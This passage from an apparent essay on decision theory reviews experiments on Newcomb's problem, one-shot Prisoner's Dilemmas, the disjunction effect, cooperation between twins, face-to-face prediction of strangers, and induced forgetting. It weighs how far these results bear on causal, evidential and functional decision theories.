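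Aaronson regards this as an unsolved scientific question. He thinks it is easy to imagine worlds, consistent with all known physics and biology, in which an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain without destroying it, and others in which nobody could. A person would be free in Aaronson's sense only if no outsider could reliably give even the odds of what she will do. A radioactive atom doesn't meet this standard, because physicists can give exact odds for when it will decay. He says his picture is false if human brains turn out to be as predictable as a computer with a random number generator.

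Neal distinguishes between simulating a particular person's brain and building a system that merely behaves like some human being. Only the first would give that person a copy. He thinks a good approximation is probably possible in principle, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently than they would, because their decisions depend on small details such as which memory surfaces.

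The answer matters for cases that need an exact or nearly exact copy, including Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is almost never wrong. It matters much less for predictors that are right 60% or 70% of the time, because they can rely on statistics about how groups of people usually choose. Such statistics could still be informative even if every individual were free in Aaronson's sense in some decisions.

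### How do forgetting and temptation differ from a reset?

A woman who can't remember whether she has taken today's pill is in something like the absent-minded driver's position. If her rule is to take a pill whenever she is unsure, she may take two, and if her rule is to skip it, she may take none. But she can look at the clock, count the pills left in the packet, or buy a box with a compartment for each day. CDT recommends buying the box, because it will prevent mistakes. An operator who resets a program can remove all such clues, along with any note the program has left for itself.

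The closest human equivalent may be transient global amnesia, a rare condition that usually passes within a day. Patients can't form new memories and may ask the same question every few minutes. But their surroundings and bodies keep changing, so no two occasions are exactly alike.

People sometimes rely on thinking the same way at different times. Someone who has forgotten where she hid a spare key can look where she would hide it now. When she hides it, she can choose a place where she would later think to look. Explaining this needs no new theory either, because putting the key there causes the search to succeed.

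Temptation is a better candidate. Suppose a smoker gets 10 units of pleasure from a cigarette and later loses 15 units of health, but counts everything in the future at half its value. Today's cigarette seems worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. Tomorrow's cigarette, seen from today, seems worth half of 10 − 15, or −2.5. She therefore wants to smoke today and stop tomorrow, but tomorrow she will again want to smoke that day and stop the next.

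The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued that people resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. If smoking today means that a smoker should expect more than one extra cigarette in future, abstaining now is better even by her present values. CDT and EDT usually both recommend abstaining here, because today's cigarette strengthens the habit and the memory of giving in may weaken her resolve. The theories disagree only if today's choice is a sign of how strong her will already is and has no effect on later choices. EDT then recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking, as in the lesion case. In real life it is hard to tell whether a choice affects later ones or is only a sign of them. If an operator resets a program between choices, no habit or memory carries over, so any link between the choices has to come from their common code.

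### What if other people can tell what someone will do?

The driver in the hitchhiker problem can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Real people are less accurate, but the philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that they don't need to be nearly so accurate. He compared people who defect whenever it benefits them with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. He assumed that people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

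Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, half are defectors, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a defector, she mistakenly cooperates 20% of the time and defects the rest of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 1.7 points and defectors 1.4. If defectors could fool them 40% of the time, the averages would be 1.6 and 1.8, so defectors would do better.

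In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explained how people might reveal their dispositions. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating may show it by blushing or by her tone of voice, and people without such feelings find these signs hard to fake. Others can then identify her as a partner they can trust.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this as a reason to become trustworthy. Gauthier went further and held that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts it leads to are also rational. FDT's defenders hold a similar view.

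The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use translucency differently in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). In their model, a player who considers switching from cooperating to defecting also considers that the other player might notice and respond. Suppose the other player would detect the switch with probability *t* and, if so, would defect too. Cooperating is then worth 3, and defecting is worth 5(1 − *t*) + *t*, or 5 − 4*t*, so cooperating is at least as good if *t* is 1/2 or more. This is ordinary causal reasoning, because the other player can detect the intention before acting.

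Soares claimed in a 2014 post, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, that people face such problems all the time, because others constantly judge how they will behave and act on those judgments. In a job interview, for example, an employer wants someone who will stay for two years, and an applicant says that she will. Suppose the job is worth $20,000 to someone who would leave when a better offer comes, and $15,000 to someone who would turn the offer down. Being someone who would stay is then the better policy if interviewers hire such people more than 4/3 times as often as people who would leave.

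A CDT agent who has the job and then gets the better offer may still have reasons to stay. She may need a reference, expect to work with the same people again, or have signed a contract that makes leaving expensive. She may also have trained herself to keep her word because she knew it would help her in interviews. If none of this applies, and she doesn't care about the employer, she is in the same position as the hitchhiker in the city. Staying is then rational only under a theory such as FDT or UDT, and only if the interviewer's judgement depended on how she would decide. Soares is probably right that people often act on such judgements, but cases in which all the ordinary reasons are missing must be much rarer.

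## What do people do in experiments built on these cases?

Psychologists and economists have tested ordinary people on simplified versions of these cases. Many of the studies are small, and a slight change in the instructions can reverse the result. They still provide evidence about whether people reason the way any of the decision theories describes, and about how well one person can predict another.

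### How many people take one box?

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects results from the early studies of Newcomb's problem, in which most people took one box. In 1974, 483 of the 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem said they would take one box. They had chosen to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larson found that 17 of 19 participants took one box, but some may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

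In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule out that belief. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices using an existing database, though no such program existed. Of the 40, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky concluded that the one-boxers were acting as if they could influence the prediction, even if they would have denied believing it. Their conclusion assumes that there is no good reason to take one box, which defenders of EDT and FDT would dispute.

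*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments with online participants in the United States. A game show host offers the player $1,000. A machine that has made 2 million predictions without an error has already put $1 million in the player's bank account if it predicted that the player would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused, compared with 31 of 92 in the second.

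In the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine had collected information about the player before the show, recruited people from a different website, and asked four comprehension questions instead of two. They think the extra questions mattered most, because the original two covered only cases in which the machine was right. But they can't be sure, because they made all three changes at once. In each experiment they also excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the people who remained may not be typical.

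The researchers also asked people to imagine forgetting their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal decision theorist would take the $1,000 but hope to learn that she had refused it, since that would mean she was almost certainly a millionaire. Yet in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the money preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may have thought the question was about which choice they approved of. If they didn't, they don't seem to have taken the money for the reasons that defenders of causal decision theory give.

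Few of these studies involved real money. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes experiments that paid people according to their choices. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only that box. The researchers didn't say how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. In the first study, 41% of people took one box, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined whether the $3 was there. In the second, 42% to 45% took one box with an AI and 15% with a random device.

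| Experiment or survey | People | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| *Thinking through uncertainty*, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| The same, second experiment | 92 | 34% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study, AI predictor | 100 | 41% |
| The same, second study, AI predictor | about 300 | 42–45% |

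Naito and Shirado think that the AI made people more likely to reason as EDT recommends, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. With prizes of $1 and $3, an EDT agent takes one box only if 3R is greater than 1 + 3(1 − R), so the accuracy R must exceed 2/3. Participants in the second study thought, on average, that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and one-boxers gave similar estimates to two-boxers. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so an EDT agent with the average belief would take both, though some participants may have put the accuracy above 2/3. How often people gave up the $1 when a random device filled the other box also indicates how much confusion to expect, since none of the theories recommends doing so.

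In another study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty. One-boxing became less common over time, but 31% still took only the empty box in the last round.

Naito and Shirado also gave 303 people three everyday stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, and has made an offer only if it predicted that the participant wouldn't interview elsewhere. A second company then invites the participant to an interview. Across the three stories, people gave up the extra benefit (here, the interview) 27% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when human experts had made it and 11% when there was no prediction. The stories involved no money, and someone might decline the interview out of loyalty to the first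 company.

### Why does cooperation fall when the other player's move is known?

People often cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and kindness or a sense of fairness could explain this without any reasoning about similar players. Shafir and Tversky devised an experiment that helps to tell these explanations apart. Eighty people played a series of computer games for real payoffs, each against a different stranger, with no feedback between games. In some games, the computer told them the other player's move before they chose. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) summarises the results, and *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) reports a 2006 replication by Busemeyer and Matthews.

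| What the player knew | Cooperated, 1992 | Cooperated, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| The other player defected | 3% | 9% |
| The other player cooperated | 16% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 34% |

People cooperated most when they didn't know what the other player had chosen. If they cooperated only out of fairness, they should have cooperated most after learning that the other player had cooperated. The result is also odd if people work out what they would do in each case, because someone who would cooperate 3% of the time against a defector and 16% of the time against a cooperator should cooperate between 3% and 16% of the time when she doesn't know which she faces. Researchers call the higher rate of cooperation under uncertainty a disjunction effect.

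CDT can't explain this pattern, because a CDT agent that cares only about its own payoff defects in all three conditions. But an EDT agent could behave this way. While the agent doesn't know the other player's move, cooperating is evidence that a similar player has cooperated too. Once the agent knows the move, its own choice provides no further evidence about that move, so it defects. An FDT agent might do the same. If the other player chose without any information, that choice could depend on what the agent's function returns without information, but not on what it returns after learning the other player's move.

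The disjunction effect also appears where the agent's choice can't be evidence of anything relevant, which weakens this explanation. Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students to imagine that they had just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now take it again. 69% accepted the second gamble when they knew they had won the first, 59% when they knew they had lost, and only 36% when they didn't know the result. Accepting the second gamble isn't evidence of how the first turned out, so an EDT agent has no reason to refuse just because it doesn't know the result.

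Shafir and colleagues think both results arise because people look for a definite reason to choose, and often fail to think through each possibility when they don't know which is true. A student who has won the first gamble can afford to lose the next, and one who has lost wants to win the money back. A student who doesn't know the result has neither reason clearly in mind. When the researchers added $400 to both results of the first gamble, so that nobody could end up with a loss, the effect disappeared. Similarly, a player who knows the other's move can see exactly what she gains by defecting, but without that knowledge she may think more about what the two players could achieve together. Neal suspects that uncertainty also makes people more inclined to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and describes his predictors in concrete detail partly to counter this.

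Asking people to guess the other player's move has a similar effect. In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (1999), Croson asked some players for a prediction before they chose. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, this reduced cooperation from 77.5% to 55% in one experiment and from 62.5% to 42.5% in another. In 2020, Tesar found that 65% of people cooperated if they chose before predicting, but 42% did if they predicted first.

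Tesar's participants were also more likely to predict that the other player would cooperate if they had already made their own choice (52%) than if they predicted first (39%). Those who chose first may have treated their choice as evidence of what others would do, or they may have been justifying it.

Making predictions can also make people more cooperative. In a 2014 experiment by Blanco and co-authors, one player moved first and the other responded. Asking people to predict what second movers would do raised cooperation by first movers from 28% to 55%. A first mover who cooperated got 14 points if the second mover cooperated and 7 if he defected. On average, people expected about half of the second movers to cooperate, so cooperating was worth about 10.5 points to a first mover, while defecting gave both players 10. In both kinds of game, making a prediction seems to push people towards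 the best response to what they expect.

Busemeyer and colleagues compare eight models of these results that use the mathematics of quantum theory. In that mathematics, the probability for an unknown case can fall outside the range of the probabilities for the known cases. The models are meant to describe people's choices and don't imply that the choices are rational.

### Do people choose acts that are only good signs?

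Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested more directly whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. They had 38 students put a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that people who tolerate the cold better after exercise tend to live longer, and told others the opposite. After exercise, tolerance changed in the direction the students had been told was a good sign.

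Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't make anyone live longer, so CDT gives no reason to do it, but EDT doesn't clearly recommend it either. A student who knows she is holding out to get good news should realise that her tolerance now reflects her effort rather than her health, so it is good news only if she ignores that effort. *Effort denial in self-deception* reports a later experiment in which women changed their pain tolerance in the direction that suggested better skin in future, but their reports of how hard they had tried went in the opposite direction. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people can deceive themselves in this way only if they have some freedom to see an act as something they observed about themselves rather than something they did.

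Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment is closer to a real disagreement between EDT and CDT. They gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters determine an election's margin of victory. Under one theory, a student could take her own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too, while under the other, her vote was no evidence about the result. Her vote had the same effect on the count in both cases, so according to CDT she had an equally strong reason to vote. More students said they would vote under the first theory. But the students only reported what they would do, and they may have found one theory more inspiring than the other.

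### Do twins cooperate because they think alike?

Identical twins are the nearest thing to human copies. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs of twins, aged 10 to 82, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The review *Social development of twins* notes that the identical twins cooperated more. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, also found differences in cooperation and competition between 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of children in Singapore.

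Affection could also make identical twins more cooperative than fraternal twins, even if nobody reasoned about similar choices. Suppose each twin counts the other's points at a fraction w of her own, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a twin who cooperates, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w must be above 2/3. Against a twin who defects, cooperating is better if 5w is more than 1 + w, so w must be above 1/4. If w matched the share of genes that twins have in common, it would be 1 for identical twins and about 1/2 for fraternal twins. Identical twins would then always cooperate, while fraternal twins would defect against a cooperator.

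Segal and Hershberger tested a hypothesis about genetic relatedness and examined whether cooperation was related to how close the twins felt and how similar their IQs were. Because the twins played repeatedly, they could also have cooperated in response to each other's earlier moves.

Shafir and Tversky's method would provide a better test. If researchers told one twin in a one-shot game that the other had already cooperated, affection would still give her a reason to cooperate, but any similarity in their reasoning would not. Researchers could also have twins play against strangers and record how often both twins in a pair make the same choice. One experiment used 324 pairs of twins to study the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* reports that people's sense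 of fairness was found to be at least partly genetic. Twins may therefore choose similarly in part because of their genes, but this similarity is much weaker than that between agents running identical code.

Similarity can also matter between people who aren't related. The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed in 2009 that people cooperate when they think the other player is similar enough to them, and that the necessary level depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, his formula gives

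$$\frac{5-0}{(5-0)+(3-1)}=\frac57$$

EDT gives the same threshold, since both treat similarity as the chance that the two players make the same choice. Fischer found support for the idea in two experiments. But people may also like those who seem similar to them, so more cooperation with similar strangers doesn't by itself show that people are reasoning about matching choices.

### How well can people predict a stranger's choice?

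In an experiment published in 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had small groups of strangers talk for half an hour. The participants then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other and predicted what each of the others would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time. Predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, which was much better than guessing because only 26% of choices were defections.

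These figures imply that about 76% of all predictions were correct, which is above both 0.5005 and 5/7. But someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right 74% of the time without knowing anything about the individuals. The thresholds also apply to a predictor that is equally accurate whichever act a person chooses, whereas these participants correctly identified about 89% of cooperators but only about 40% of defectors.

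Suppose people like this acted as Newcomb's predictor, filling the box for anyone they expected to take one box, and were as good at recognising one-boxers as at recognising cooperators. With the usual prizes, taking one box would be worth about $890,000 and taking both about $598,000, so an EDT agent would take one. Suppose instead they played a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated only with people they expected to cooperate. Cooperating would be worth about 2.7 points and defecting about 3.4, so an EDT agent would defect, even though the overall accuracy was above 5/7. If they had been right about 76% of cooperators and 76% of defectors, cooperating would have been better, by about 2.3 points to 2.

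Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay revisited the experiment in 2016 and again found that people could predict better than chance after meeting face to face. In real life, people also try to mislead those judging them. Myagkov and Orbell point out in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that people have reason both to look for cooperative partners and to persuade others that they will cooperate themselves.

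### How do researchers make people forget?

Researchers can't erase a person's memory between two exits, so they have tried other ways of recreating the absent-minded driver's problem. In 2002, Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's version, in which two people act as the driver, one at each exit. Nobody has to forget anything, but the two players can behave differently. Deck and Sarangi tried to overload people with decisions so that they would lose track of what they had done.

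In 2014, Levati, Uhl and Zultan compared two ways to reproduce the driver's forgetting in an experiment. One overloaded participants so that they forgot. The other imitated forgetting by assigning participants' decisions to exits at random, so that they couldn't tell which exit a decision would apply to. Participants departed from their earlier plans under both methods. This suggests that real people make the same mistake as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, but it doesn't show that the driver has a good reason to change his plan. Overload may also make people choose badly for reasons other than forgetting. In the random-assignment condition, participants could still remember their decisions, so they didn't have to treat both exits alike.

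In 2019, Colombo, Lai and Crupi gave people different descriptions of the Sleeping Beauty problem and asked for their judgements. The answers fit neither the halfer's view nor the thirder's. People treated information about which waking it was as relevant to the coin toss, but gave it less weight than thirders do. The participants were only imagining Beauty's situation, so the results show how people judge a description of memory loss, not what they would believe after losing their memory.

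### Can experiments show which choice is rational?

Philosophers don't agree on Newcomb's problem either. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box, and about 40% accepted or leaned towards taking both. The rest were undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or held some other view. A large majority for either answer would show what philosophers find convincing, but the majority could still be wrong.

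Observed choices also include many ordinary mistakes. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer that they knew was using the grim trigger strategy, so they had no other person to be kind to. Still, only 1–3% of participants played exactly as standard theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. If people often depart from standard theory in a game this simple, a choice that matches EDT or CDT is weak evidence that the person is following that theory.

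Experiments can weaken arguments that rely on intuition. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that people take one box because they unconsciously assume that such a strong correlation must be causal. If so, their intuitions give EDT little support. But a one-boxer can also question the intuitions reported in the second experiment. Its extra questions drew attention to cases in which the machine is wrong, although it had never made a mistake in 2 million predictions, and people may have taken the $1,000 because this made a very unlikely outcome seem important. The experiment can't show which group was thinking more clearly.

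Experiments are more useful for finding the numbers to put into the theories. Better studies of twins, similar strangers and face-to-face prediction could show how often people's choices match, and whether they match because people reason alike. But these studies, like experiments on programs, can't show whether a match should affect anyone's choice.
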